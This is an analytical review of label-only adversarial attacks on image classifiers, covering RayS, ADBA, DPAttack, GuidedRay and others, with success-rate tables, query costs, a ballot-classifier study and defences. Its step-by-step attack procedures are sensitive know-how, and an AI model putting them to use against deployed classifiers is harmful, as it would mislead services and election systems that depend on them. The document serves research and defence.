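Prior-OPT, which Ma, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds directions from surrogate models to the random ones. To get each direction, the attacker finds the surrogate's boundary along w, holds that distance fixed and computes how the surrogate's scores change as the ray turns. This avoids differentiating through a binary search, which isn't possible. The result is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's g, because a change in score at the boundary produces a proportional change in distance.

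PARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, combines these surrogate gradients with ARS-OPT's momentum. It makes the gradients perpendicular to one another and to the random directions, then measures the slope of the victim model's boundary distance along each direction. If a surrogate gradient does not affect that distance, the measured slope is near zero and the gradient has little influence on the update.

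A good surrogate saves many queries. If its gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the victim's, an attacker would need about 2,400 random probes to find an equally well-aligned direction in 150,528 dimensions. With the surrogate, the attacker can measure the slope along its gradient with a single binary search.

The benefit depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. After 2,000 untargeted queries against Swin, ARS-OPT had a mean norm of 41.91. PARS-OPT reached 29.26 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, and adding ConViT, another transformer, lowered it to 12.73. The pattern was similar for CLIP, a model trained on images and text, with a vision transformer as its image network. After 10,000 queries, the mean norm was 24.02 for ARS-OPT, compared with 11.55 for PARS-OPT with the ResNet-50 surrogate and 10.61 with ConViT.

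Surrogates helped less in the targeted attacks. By 20,000 queries, PARS-OPT and ARS-OPT had reached almost the same perturbation norm, and within the subspace the surrogates made the result worse on both networks. A targeted attack starts at an image of another class, far from the source image, where two models' boundaries may have less in common.

### Flipping blocks of signs

Under an L-infinity limit, an attacker may change every pixel value by the full permitted amount. If the boundary is flat, the attacker should do so, because each value then contributes as much as possible to crossing it, and the only choice left is whether to raise or lower each value. *ADBA* cites earlier work as proof that the best perturbation always has this form. That is true for a flat boundary, but for real networks it is a pattern seen in experiments.

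*RayS*, published by Chen and Gu in 2020, therefore searches only among lists of +1 and −1. It starts with +1 everywhere and proceeds in levels:

1. Split the list into two halves.
2. Flip all signs in one block, and keep the flip if it brings the boundary nearer.
3. Do the same for every other block at this level.
4. Split each block in half and repeat.

The large early blocks work because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, which is also why low-frequency subspaces are useful. An ImageNet image needs 18 levels to reach blocks of a single value. The first seven levels take 254 flips and end with blocks of 1,176 values.

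In the flat model, the distance to the boundary is inversely proportional to Σ n_i s_i, where n_i is the gradient of the score S with respect to pixel value i and s_i is the sign of the current direction at that pixel value. Flipping a block's signs therefore helps if the block's part of the sum is negative. If the block contains both correct and incorrect signs, their contributions partly cancel out, and the attacker may have to wait for smaller blocks.

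In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues try to prove that such searches approach the gradient's signs. The formula in their first theorem, which concerns random sign patterns, gives about 15 trillion patterns for a 50% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient on CIFAR-10, while a direct normal approximation gives about 47 million. Neither number describes RayS, which keeps every flip that helps. On a flat boundary, flipping the signs for a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values one at a time would recover every gradient sign in 3,072 tests.

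The second theorem covers the search by blocks, but it assumes that each level selects nearly the most influential block, which is close to assuming the conclusion. RayS also tries flips in order and accepts any that helps, without looking for the best one.

### Comparing directions without locating the boundary

RayS measures each boundary distance with a binary search that takes about ten queries. ADBA also flips blocks, but it compares two flips at a time and stops each comparison as soon as it is clear which one is better.

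Suppose the current radius is 0.20, and the boundary lies at 0.13 after the first flip and 0.17 after the second. Both images are adversarial at 0.20, so ADBA tries 0.10, where both fail. At 0.15 only the first succeeds, so ADBA keeps the first flip and sets the radius to 0.15. This takes six queries, while two binary searches would take about 20. If neither flip had worked at 0.20, ADBA would have rejected both after two queries.

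A variant, ADBA-md, sets each new radius to the median of an estimated distribution of boundary distances. According to *ADBA*, it needs four queries on average to tell two directions apart. This follows if the two distances are independent draws from that distribution. Each then has an even chance of lying below the median, so a test separates them half the time, and telling them apart takes two tests on average, at two queries each.

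The shortcut discards some useful results. If both flips bring a flat boundary nearer, making both would bring it nearer still, but ADBA keeps only one. The stored radius is also just an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. In the example, the boundary is at 0.13 and ADBA records 0.15, so a later flip that moves it out to 0.14 would look like an improvement.

### DPAttack's starting pattern

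RayS and ADBA start by brightening the whole image, which a good classifier tolerates well. DPAttack, the method proposed in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, instead derives its first direction from the source image:

1. Convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each into small square blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels.
2. Apply the DCT to every block.
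3. For each frequency and channel, compute the standard deviation of the coefficient across all blocks.
4. Draw random noise for each coefficient from a normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation.
5. Convert the noise back to pixels and keep only the sign of each change.

The result is a pattern made of patches of +1 and patches of −1, and making it requires no queries. The table compares the distance to ResNet-50's boundary for several starting directions.

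| Starting direction | Mean L-infinity distance | Median L-infinity distance | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 (ADBA) | 0.354 | 0.339 | 114.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 | 49.4 |
| Alternating segments of +1 and −1 | 0.108 | 0.072 | 39.3 |
| Randomly coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 | 35.1 |
| Image statistics | 0.078 | 0.069 | 28.9 |

The start based on image statistics is the closest by every measure, and its mean L-infinity distance is less than a quarter of ADBA's. The L-infinity comparison with Gaussian noise exaggerates its advantage, because the norm of that noise depends on the largest of 150,528 random values. By the L2 norm, Gaussian noise is 1.7 times as far away.

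Much simpler patterns achieve most of the improvement. Alternating segments give almost the same median distance without using any information from the image. A coarse pattern of opposing changes therefore seems to matter more than the image's own statistics.

### Do image statistics predict sensitivity?

DPAttack is based on the assumption that a model is most sensitive at the frequencies where the image varies most. To test this, DPAttack's developers added noise to 1,000 ImageNet images at one frequency at a time and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They then correlated this sensitivity with the variation in clean images.

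| Channel | ViT-B-32 (vision transformer) | ResNet-50 | Hardened WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Blue difference | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Red difference | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

The correlation is strong in all three channels for the transformer but absent in the brightness channel for ResNet-50. The developers describe it as strong and significant for both models, which their own figures contradict. They also report that every model they tested was much more sensitive to brightness than to colour, so the premise fails for ResNet-50 in the channel to which it is most sensitive.

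DPAttack's advantage over ADBA was larger on ResNet-50, where the correlation is missing, than on the transformer, where it is present. With 50 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55.0% of images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. On the transformer, the figures were 30.0% and 17.0%. The models differ in other ways, but these results are poor evidence that the correlation causes the advantage.

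Another test replaced the image statistics with the single frequency to which ResNet-50 is most sensitive. This raised the success rate on ResNet-50 by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries but lowered it on the transformer by 21 points. A label-only attacker doesn't know the victim's sensitive frequencies, so the image statistics are a compromise that works reasonably well on different models.

A more basic problem is that DPAttack does not meet the condition of its developers' theorem. The theorem states that the starting pattern agrees with the signs of the gradient more often than chance if the random noise is positively correlated with a stand-in for the gradient. But DPAttack draws this noise with mean zero and without any information about the gradient. Every pattern is as likely as its exact opposite, so the average agreement is no better than chance.

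Matching the frequencies can increase the magnitude of the agreement but can't determine its sign. A random step in a low-frequency subspace gains the same advantage. Frequency matching can still help an untargeted attack a great deal, because several wrong classes may surround the source image, and both a pattern and its opposite may reach one of them.

### Searching over runs of equal sign

After choosing a starting direction, DPAttack improves it by flipping signs in blocks, as ADBA does. However, it never splits a run, which is a stretch of consecutive identical signs in the list of pixel values. Consider the eight signs + + + − − + + −. RayS would first split them into + + + − and − + + −, cutting the second run in two. DPAttack treats the list as four units of lengths 3, 2, 2 and 1. It flips large groups of units first and then smaller ones.

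An ImageNet image has about 20,000 runs if the DCT blocks are 4 pixels wide and about 6,000 if they are 16 pixels wide, compared with 150,528 individual values. When only one of two flips succeeds, the attack also saves a promising direction and compares it with later candidates.

The developers claim to prove that this search agrees with the gradient at least as well as RayS's at every query count. They argue that flipping a block containing two neighbouring runs is partly wasted, because the runs have opposite signs and their effects cancel out. But the effect of flipping a run depends on whether its signs match the gradient's. If the direction is + + − − and the gradient's signs are − − + +, all four signs are wrong. Flipping the whole block corrects them in one step, while flipping the runs separately takes two.

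Searching over runs, like searching a small subspace, speeds up early progress but limits the final precision. The DPAttack paper reports more than 50,000 stretches of same-sign values in the gradient of a typical image, several times the number of runs. Many runs must therefore contain pixel values that need opposite changes, and DPAttack can correct them all only by splitting the run.

The experiments support the search better than the proof does. The table gives success rates within 500 queries. With a "combined start", DPAttack chooses between the image-based pattern and a pattern of coloured squares.

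| Starting direction | ViT, ADBA's search | ViT, search over runs | Hardened WideResNet, ADBA's search | Hardened WideResNet, search over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Alternating segments | 63.5% | 82.5% | 27.5% | 44.0% |
| Image statistics | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Combined start | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

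The new start barely improves ADBA's search on the transformer and makes it worse on the hardened network. At this budget, the patterned starts are useful only with the search over runs. With that search, alternating segments are only 3 percentage points (six of the 200 test images) behind image statistics on each network.

The start matters more at smaller budgets. On the transformer, removing the search over runs lowered the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points with budgets of up to 100 queries, but by 11 points with 300.

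### Success with few queries

The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 within an L-infinity norm of 0.05, which is about 13 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. One version of DPAttack uses a fixed DCT block size, and the other chooses a size for each image.

| Queries allowed | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed block size | DPAttack, size chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
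| 20 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With a fixed block size, DPAttack reached 37.0% after ten queries and did not improve over the next ten. For these images, the starting pattern probably lies within the limit or very close to it, so the attack needs almost no search. By 500 queries, DPAttack leads ADBA by only a few percentage points.

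The results at five and ten queries use a fixed block size that the developers chose for its average success rate across the tested budgets, which an attacker would not know beforehand. Generating a first direction takes no queries, but choosing the block size for each image takes about 15 on a standard model, which explains the 0.0% at five queries. Comparing the image-based pattern with the coloured squares takes about 13 more.

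On four commercial image-labelling services, the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size succeeded on 75% to 100% of images at the same limit, with about 20 queries per success, while ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. Against a large CLIP model, DPAttack's success rate within 50 queries was 39.5%, compared with 7.5% for ADBA.

The DPAttack developers' comparison under an L2 limit of 5 is less convincing. After 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, DPAttack with a fixed block size succeeded on 67.5% of images, compared with 34.0% for CGBA and 10.0% for HopSkipJumpAttack. In the CGBA paper, the median norms at the same budget were 1.44 for CGBA and 3.76 for HopSkipJumpAttack, so both attacks met the limit on at least half of the images, CGBA by a wide margin. Either this version of ResNet-50 was much harder to fool, or the competing attacks ran with poor settings.

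All these results are for untargeted attacks. A targeted version would need a starting direction that leads to a chosen class, but noise based on the source image contains no information about that class. The developers suggest adding the Fourier phase of a picture from the target class, which encodes where its patterns lie, but they have not tested this.

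## How many queries the attacks need

DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on more than half of its test images within 50 queries, while AHA's main tests allowed 20,000 queries per image. These figures don't measure the attacks' relative efficiency, because the two attacks had different goals and different limits on how much they could change an image.

The table lists published results from the largest query budget to the smallest. The rows for RayS, HopSkipJumpAttack and SurFree come from the survey by Mahmood and Rathbun, and the GuidedRay rows come from Yuan and colleagues. The budget for RayS comes from *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a critical review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks.

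| Attack | Queries allowed | Goal | Data and victim model | Norm limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEBA, spatial | 20,000 | Targeted | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | L2, 12.3 | 98% |
| QEBA | 20,000 | Targeted | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L2, 12.3 | 57% |
| AHA | 20,000 | Targeted | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L2, 12.3 | 96% |
| RayS | 10,000 | Untargeted | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 98.9% |
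| HopSkipJumpAttack | 10,000 | Untargeted | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 23.7% |
| GuidedRay | 5,000 | Targeted | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.03 | 81.0% |
| GuidedRay | 5,000 | Targeted | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | L-infinity, 0.2 | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay | 5,000 | Untargeted | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | L-infinity, 0.03 | 93.9% |
| BayesAttack | 1,000 | Untargeted | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L2, 20 | 66.7% |
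| SurFree | 500 | Listed as targeted | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | L2, 30 | 90% |
| DPAttack | 50 | Untargeted | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 55.0% |

### Which rows can be compared

Two results are directly comparable only if they share the same goal, images, victim model, norm limit and budget. Only two pairs of rows meet these conditions, AHA with QEBA on ResNet-50 and RayS with HopSkipJumpAttack. The two QEBA rows have the same goal, limit and budget, but the success rate is 98% in one test and 57% in the other, which used a different network and different images.

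Mahmood and Rathbun describe each published success rate by three conditions: whether the label must be wrong, whether the attack must stay within a query budget, and whether the change must stay within a norm limit. For example, they compare two score-based attacks on Inception-v3. ZO-ADMM has a success rate close to 100%, but that rate includes every misclassified image, however large the change. Square Attack's rate of 92.2% includes only misclassified images whose change is within an L2 norm of 5, which is much harder to achieve.

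They also object to papers that report only a median norm, because the median does not give the share of images that the model misclassifies. This is a minor problem for most decision-based attacks, because every run ends with a misclassified image, so a median norm of 8 means that the attack would succeed on half of the images at a limit of 8.

Their own table of results makes such a comparison misleading by mislabeling QEBA's limit. The limit is a mean squared error of 0.001, equivalent to an L2 norm of 12.3, but the table lists it as an L2 norm of 0.001. Beside SurFree's L2 limit of 30, it therefore looks 30,000 times stricter, when it was only about 2.4 times stricter.

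The table also lists SurFree's 500-query test as targeted. This is probably a mistake, because HopSkipJumpAttack brought 56% of images within a norm of 30 in that test, while its median norm was still 88 after 400 queries in the targeted attacks by Swaminathan and Akgün.

### How the stopping point changes the ranking

The table gives success rates for targeted attacks that Yuan and colleagues ran on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity limit of 0.03. BounceAttack, a geometric attack from 2024, was the strongest competing attack at the largest query budget.

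| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| BounceAttack | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |

Among the three older attacks, RayS was the best at 1,000 queries and the worst at 5,000. Its performance levels off because it often fails to find a direction that leads to the target class. In a separate test, it found one for only 41.6% of the images within 10,000 queries. RayS did better than BounceAttack at 1,000 queries but worse at 5,000, so which of the two a researcher would recommend depends on the query budget tested.

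The average number of queries can mislead even more, because researchers usually calculate it over successful attacks only. An attack that succeeds only on easy images can seem to need few queries. On Inception-v3, HopSkipJumpAttack averaged 652 queries per success and RayS averaged 748, although RayS fooled four times as many images.

A fairer average counts each failure as using the full query budget. With a budget of 10,000, HopSkipJumpAttack then averages about 7,800 queries per image and RayS about 850. On CIFAR-10, RayS and GuidedRay have almost equal averages over successes (1,664 and 1,628), but including failures this way raises them to about 3,700 and 2,270.

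Yuan and colleagues also report the area under the curve of success rate against queries, divided by the budget. The corrected average equals the budget times one minus this area, so either figure can be calculated from the other. GuidedRay's area on CIFAR-10 was 0.546, which again gives a corrected average of about 2,270 queries.

### Why a chosen label costs more

GuidedRay shows most clearly on ImageNet how much harder a targeted attack is. With 5,000 queries against the same network, it succeeded on 93.9% of images when any wrong label would do, but on only 40.2% when the label was chosen in advance, even though the targeted attack had a norm limit almost seven times as large.

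Like RayS, GuidedRay searches only directions made of +1 and −1. The attacker gets a direction by recording whether each pixel value in a reference image is higher or lower than in the source image. The direction doesn't include the size of each difference, so following it may not lead to the target class even if the reference belongs to that class.

In the ImageNet test described earlier, Yuan and colleagues tried 200 distances along each direction. Even so, only 10.1% of directions from target-class images reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of directions from other images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the rates were 38.7% and 21.5%.

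Part of this difficulty comes from the restriction to +1 and −1. HopSkipJumpAttack and AHA don't need to search for a direction, because they can start at the reference image, which already has the target label. Their difficulty comes later, because this starting point lies in a distant and often narrow region and they have to bring it close to the source.

GuidedRay searches for its first direction as follows:

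1. Choose a target-class reference image and alter it with noise, rotation, cropping or a change of colours.
2. Record the sign of each difference between the altered reference and the source.
3. Submit one image along that direction, at the same L2 distance from the source as the altered reference.
4. If the model returns the target label, measure the distance to the boundary by binary search and improve the direction with RayS's block flips. Otherwise, discard the direction and try another.

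For a reference at an L2 distance of 90, the test image differs from the source by 90/√150,528, or 0.23, in every pixel value before clipping to the permitted range. The test can reject a good direction that reaches the target class only at another distance. But it takes one query, while a full scan like the one in the earlier experiment would take up to 200.

The reported acceptance rate of this test seems inconsistent with the results of the full scan. On ImageNet, 47.2% of directions from target-class images passed the test, but only 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at any of the 200 distances. A test at one distance should not succeed more often than a scan of the whole ray. The figures would be consistent if 47.2% were the pass rate among only the directions that reach the target class at some distance, in which case about one direction in 21 would pass overall.

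### Why more reference images help

With one reference image on ImageNet, GuidedRay found a usable direction for only 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries, and the successful searches took about 1,100 queries on average. If each attempt had an independent chance of even 1%, a search of 10,000 attempts would almost always succeed. The outcome must therefore depend largely on the particular source, target class and reference, and when a reference is bad, many altered copies of it fail too.

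A test on CIFAR-10 supports this. Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 similar directions with sets of 200 varied ones. Individual directions reached the target class about equally often in both (38% and 40%). But 98% of the varied sets contained at least one usable direction, versus 73% of the similar sets.

New reference images add more variety than altered copies. With ten references, GuidedRay found a usable direction for 75.1% of ImageNet images. The success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one reference to 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with 30.

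GuidedRay can be compared fairly with the other attacks only when it uses one reference. In that setting it reached 40.2%, slightly above the next best result, HopSkipJumpAttack's 35.5%. Its 77.4% came from using 30 references, which none of the other attacks received. The comparison also left out AHA and CGBA-H, two of the stronger targeted attacks in earlier tests.

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is also loose. It lets every pixel value change by up to 51 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and changing them all by that much gives an L2 norm of about 78. GuidedRay has little left to do once it finds a usable direction, since its success rate at 5,000 queries is only two percentage points below the share of images for which it found one. A stricter limit would test the later stage of the search much more.

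That stage matters even on CIFAR-10. When Yuan and colleagues replaced RayS's organised block flips with random ones, GuidedRay's success rate at 500 queries fell from 14.4% to 5.5%, close to the 5.2% of RayS without a reference image.

### Keeping the target image's edges

The Targeted Edge-Informed Attack (TEA), by Swaminathan and Akgün, also uses a target-class image but starts from it. The attack changes smooth areas first, on the assumption that the model recognises the target class largely by its edges.

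TEA finds the edges with a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each point. It blurs the result into a mask M, with values near 1 at edges and near 0 in smooth areas. It then moves the current image x towards the source x_s:

x ← x + a · (1 − M) · (x_s − x)

The multiplication applies to each pixel value separately, so pixels on edges change least. TEA also adds momentum and lengthens the step after each success. Once a step loses the target label, TEA switches to small square patches where the two images still differ strongly. It fades each change out towards the patch's border, because an abrupt change there would create a new edge. After 25 failures in a row, it passes the image to CGBA-H.

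In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, TEA's median L2 norm was 73.2 after 100 queries and 48.8 after 400, while AHA's was 80.4 and 71.5.

This lead applies to the early part of an attack. At a norm of 48.8, about four times the limit in the AHA tests, the image is still visibly altered. TEA therefore gives another attack a better starting point, and its advantage depends on how many queries the attacker has left for that second attack.

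### Comparing attacks with equal knowledge

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and sorted them by what the attacker has: the ability to query the model, the information in each answer, and the amount and quality of relevant data. They argue that researchers should compare attacks under the same assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and show how a claimed advantage can disappear under such a comparison.

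Suya and colleagues give the example of ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that uses four surrogate models. It needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which had no surrogates. They then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way, by first trying adversarial images made on the surrogates and running Square Attack only where those failed. This combination needed 117 queries on average and fooled the classifier on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

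The same problem arises when label-only attacks that use pre-trained networks or surrogates are compared with attacks that do not. PARS-OPT, for example, needs to be compared with other attacks that start from a surrogate's adversarial image.

Suya and colleagues also recommend testing with targeted attacks and hardened models, because easy tasks do not separate good attacks from weak ones. On Inception-v3, Square Attack fooled about 35% of images with its first query, which adds a random pattern before the attacker gets any answer. An untargeted success rate of 40% after a few queries may therefore be a poor measure of the search. Reporting the success rate of one random pattern would show how much the later queries add.

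Not having confidence scores is also more clearly a disadvantage in targeted attacks. In one comparison by Suya and colleagues, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while an attack with all the confidence scores succeeded on nearly all of them.

One suggestion is to measure computing time as well as queries. BayesAttack had a higher success rate than RayS at small query budgets, but RayS did much better given the same computing time. BayesAttack slows down as its record of queries grows, because it refits its model to the whole record each time. Computing time matters most when queries are free, for instance if the victim model runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own hardware.

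A shared benchmark such as BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, removes the need to combine figures from separate papers, but the ranking of attacks still depends on the chosen attack goal, perturbation limit and query budget.

### The least number of queries possible

Each answer contains a limited amount of information, so a better attack can save only so many queries. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Gluch and Urbanke, 2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries based on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly how uncertain their position is. A simpler counting argument gives concrete numbers for a flat boundary.

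Suppose that the attacker searches m dimensions and has no idea where the boundary normal points. Each answer is a yes or a no, so Q answers can lead to at most 2^Q different final directions. Any one direction has a cosine of at least κ with only about (1 − κ²)^(m/2) of all possible normals. To have a reasonable chance of reaching that cosine, the attacker therefore needs at least about

Q = (m/2) · log₂[1/(1 − κ²)]

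queries. On a flat boundary, a direction with cosine κ gives a perturbation 1/κ times as long as the shortest one. The table gives the resulting minimum for all the pixel values of a 224 by 224 image and for a subspace one sixteenth as large. In the second case, the length is relative to the shortest perturbation within the subspace.

| Length relative to the shortest | 150,528 dimensions | 9,408 dimensions |
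|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1,100 | 70 |
| 3 times | 12,800 | 800 |
| 2 times | 31,200 | 2,000 |
| 1.1 times | 190,000 | 11,900 |

With random probes in the full space, HopSkipJumpAttack would need at least 59,000 queries to find a perturbation no more than twice as long as the shortest possible. That is a little under double the minimum number of queries for that length. In the test by CGBA's developers, HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation after 20,000 queries in untargeted attacks was three times as long as CGBA's. If CGBA's result was close to the shortest possible, HopSkipJumpAttack used at most about 1.6 times the minimum number of queries for the length it reached.

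So an attacker who knows nothing about the normal can save only about half of the probes by using yes-or-no answers more cleverly. Larger savings require either a looser norm limit or knowledge of where the normal is likely to point, which low-frequency subspaces and surrogate models provide. The bound also leaves out the extra queries needed when the boundary is curved and the attacker must estimate a new normal as the current point moves.

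An attacker could in principle learn more from each answer, because a label from 1,000 classes can carry up to about ten bits of information. These attacks use only whether the label is one the attacker wants.

### What the queries cost

Google Cloud Vision charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries when Li and colleagues tested PPBA in 2020. At that price, the budgets for one image would cost:

| Queries | Cost at the 2020 price |
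|---|---|
| 50 | $0.08 |
| 500 | $0.75 |
| 5,000 | $7.50 |
| 20,000 | $30 |
| 1,200,000 (a full Boundary Attack) | $1,800 |

An attacker also pays for queries in failed attacks, so the number of queries paid for per success is the corrected average number of queries divided by the success rate. For targeted attacks on ImageNet with 5,000 queries and one reference, these queries cost about $13 for GuidedRay and $16 for HopSkipJumpAttack. Counting only the queries in successful attacks would put the costs at $1.75 and $2.48.

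Preparation can cost far more than the attack. The Policy-Driven Attack needs at least 25 million queries to pre-train its ImageNet network, which would cost $37,500 at the same price. For most of the other attacks, price would do little to deter an attacker who needs only a few images, and rate limits or the risk of detection may matter more.

### A test on ballot marks

In most of these measurements, the attacker alters a standard photograph and sends it directly to the model. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the image also has to survive printing and scanning. The targets were eight experimental classifiers that decide whether a ballot bubble is blank or filled. Vendors have proposed machine learning for this task in the United States, but election systems have not fully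 adopted it.

Each of the three label-only attacks had 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight classifiers on the altered images, with 500 images per classifier.

| Attack | Norm limit | Accuracy, digital images | Accuracy after printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | L-infinity, 0.063 | 47% | 93% |
| RayS | L-infinity, 0.063 | 60% | 91% |
| SurFree | L2, 2 | 63% | 100% |

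The digital attacks seem to have worked mainly on one kind of mark. Half of the images showed blank bubbles and half showed filled ones, and many classifiers ended with an accuracy of almost exactly 50%. That would be consistent with attacks that succeeded on nearly all images of one class and almost none of the other.

The norm limits came mostly from an earlier study in which six election-security experts judged which changes were too faint to notice, which is a better basis than limits set by convention. However, Acharya and colleagues raised the L2 limit to 2 because SurFree had no successes below that, so SurFree's digital result depends on a limit chosen to let it succeed.

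Printing and scanning removed most of the attacks' effect. Five of the eight classifiers made no errors on the printed images from any of the label-only attacks. One likely reason is that a label-only attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so its final image lies just across the decision boundary. A small distortion from the printer or scanner can move the image back across that boundary.

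In the earlier study, Acharya and colleagues found a much smaller effect for a white-box attack. Printing and scanning raised one transformer's accuracy by 4 percentage points against that attack, compared with 17 against RayS and 19 against ADBA. A query budget large enough to fool a model with a digital file may therefore be of little use when the attacker cannot control the exact pixel values the model receives.

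## Defences: hardened models, altered inputs and query monitoring

Printing and scanning protected the ballot classifiers by accident. A classifier's operator can try to get a similar effect by altering each image before the model receives it. Other defences harden the model, randomise its answers or search incoming queries for signs of an attack.

Li and colleagues also ran their CIFAR-10 test of AHA against two kinds of altered input and one hardened model. The test used 100 images, with up to 50,000 queries for each, and the target for each image was another of the 100. The table gives the final mean L2 norm for AHA and four other attacks.

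| Attack | No defence | Rounded pixel values | JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.27 | 6.19 | 5.16 | 2.63 |
| QEBA | 0.76 | 2.81 | 2.45 | 2.32 |
| BBA | 0.54 | 1.29 | 2.70 | 2.51 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 0.55 | 1.05 | 2.23 | 2.94 |
| AHA | 0.32 | 1.02 | 2.22 | 1.88 |

### Moving the boundary away

In adversarial training, the developer trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The network learns to keep the right label in a small region around each image, which pushes the decision boundary away from that image. The attacks work the same way but end farther from the original image. On the adversarially trained model, AHA's final perturbation has a norm of 1.88, a typical change of almost 9 levels per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 1.5 levels on the undefended model.

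Adversarial training raised the norms of all five attacks by a factor of three to ten, to between 1.88 and 2.94, as one would expect if the boundary itself had moved. AHA's final norm was 19% lower than that of QEBA, the next best attack, although QEBA progressed faster early on. Yuan and colleagues also found hardened models difficult to attack and reported that GuidedRay had a success rate of only 5.7% against an adversarially trained model.

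Adversarial training can reduce accuracy, and its protection depends on the type of training. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tested ensemble adversarial training, which uses examples made on several other models and is meant to stop transfer attacks. The error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, while the success rate of untargeted transfer attacks fell from 59–74% to 14–16%. But the Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of images, and its average number of queries rose only from about 15,000 to 20,000.

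### Hiding small changes

Rounding restricts each pixel value to a few levels, so many small changes to an image do not alter the input the model receives. JPEG compression instead rounds DCT coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies.

Rounding increased HopSkipJumpAttack's final norm 23-fold, to 6.19, but AHA's only about threefold, to a mean of 1.02. Because AHA found misclassified images much closer to the source, HopSkipJumpAttack's larger norm is due more to its search failing than to the boundary being far away.

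The size of the probes is probably the reason, though this is an inference that Li and colleagues did not test. On these images, AHA's random step is 1% of the distance to the source, which is about 31 times as long as a HopSkipJumpAttack probe.

Suppose the defender rounds pixel values to 16 evenly spaced levels and the image is at a distance of 6 from the source. A small change affects the rounded image only if it moves a pixel value across a rounding threshold. If the values are spread evenly between thresholds, one HopSkipJumpAttack probe changes about 1.3 of the 3,072 rounded values, while one AHA step changes about 40.

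HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search probably makes the problem worse. It stops where a tiny movement changes the label, and when the input is rounded, this is usually a point where a single pixel value is about to round to the next level. The labels returned for the probes then depend mostly on that one value and give little information about the boundary's overall orientation.

The other attacks' results also fit this explanation. BBA and the Evolutionary Attack also move along the boundary in fairly large steps, and their results were close to AHA's. QEBA estimates the boundary's normal from probes, as HopSkipJumpAttack does, and its results were much further from AHA's.

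An experiment in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) that added random noise to every query sent to a CIFAR-10 model also supports it. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0005, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded in 20% of runs and the Boundary Attack in 90%. At a distance of 3, this noise is 28 times as large as the change a HopSkipJumpAttack probe makes to a typical pixel value, but about the same size as a random step of 1%.

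AHA had almost no advantage over the Evolutionary Attack under either alteration, with a norm 3% lower under rounding and less than 1% lower under JPEG compression. A defence that works by confusing the search may fail against an attack designed to overcome it. Li, Shan and colleagues note that later attacks have broken nearly all earlier defences against white-box attacks, including defences that obscure the gradient.

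### Random answers

A defender can add fresh noise to every image before classifying it. Images far from the boundary almost always keep their label, but an image close to the boundary may receive a different label each time. Most honest users would notice little, but the attacker gets unreliable labels near the boundary, where the attack depends on them.

A single wrong answer sends a binary search into the half of the segment that does not contain the boundary. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, a 26-query search would be free of errors only about 6% of the time. With input noise, the early answers would be more reliable, because most of the points tested early on lie far from the boundary.

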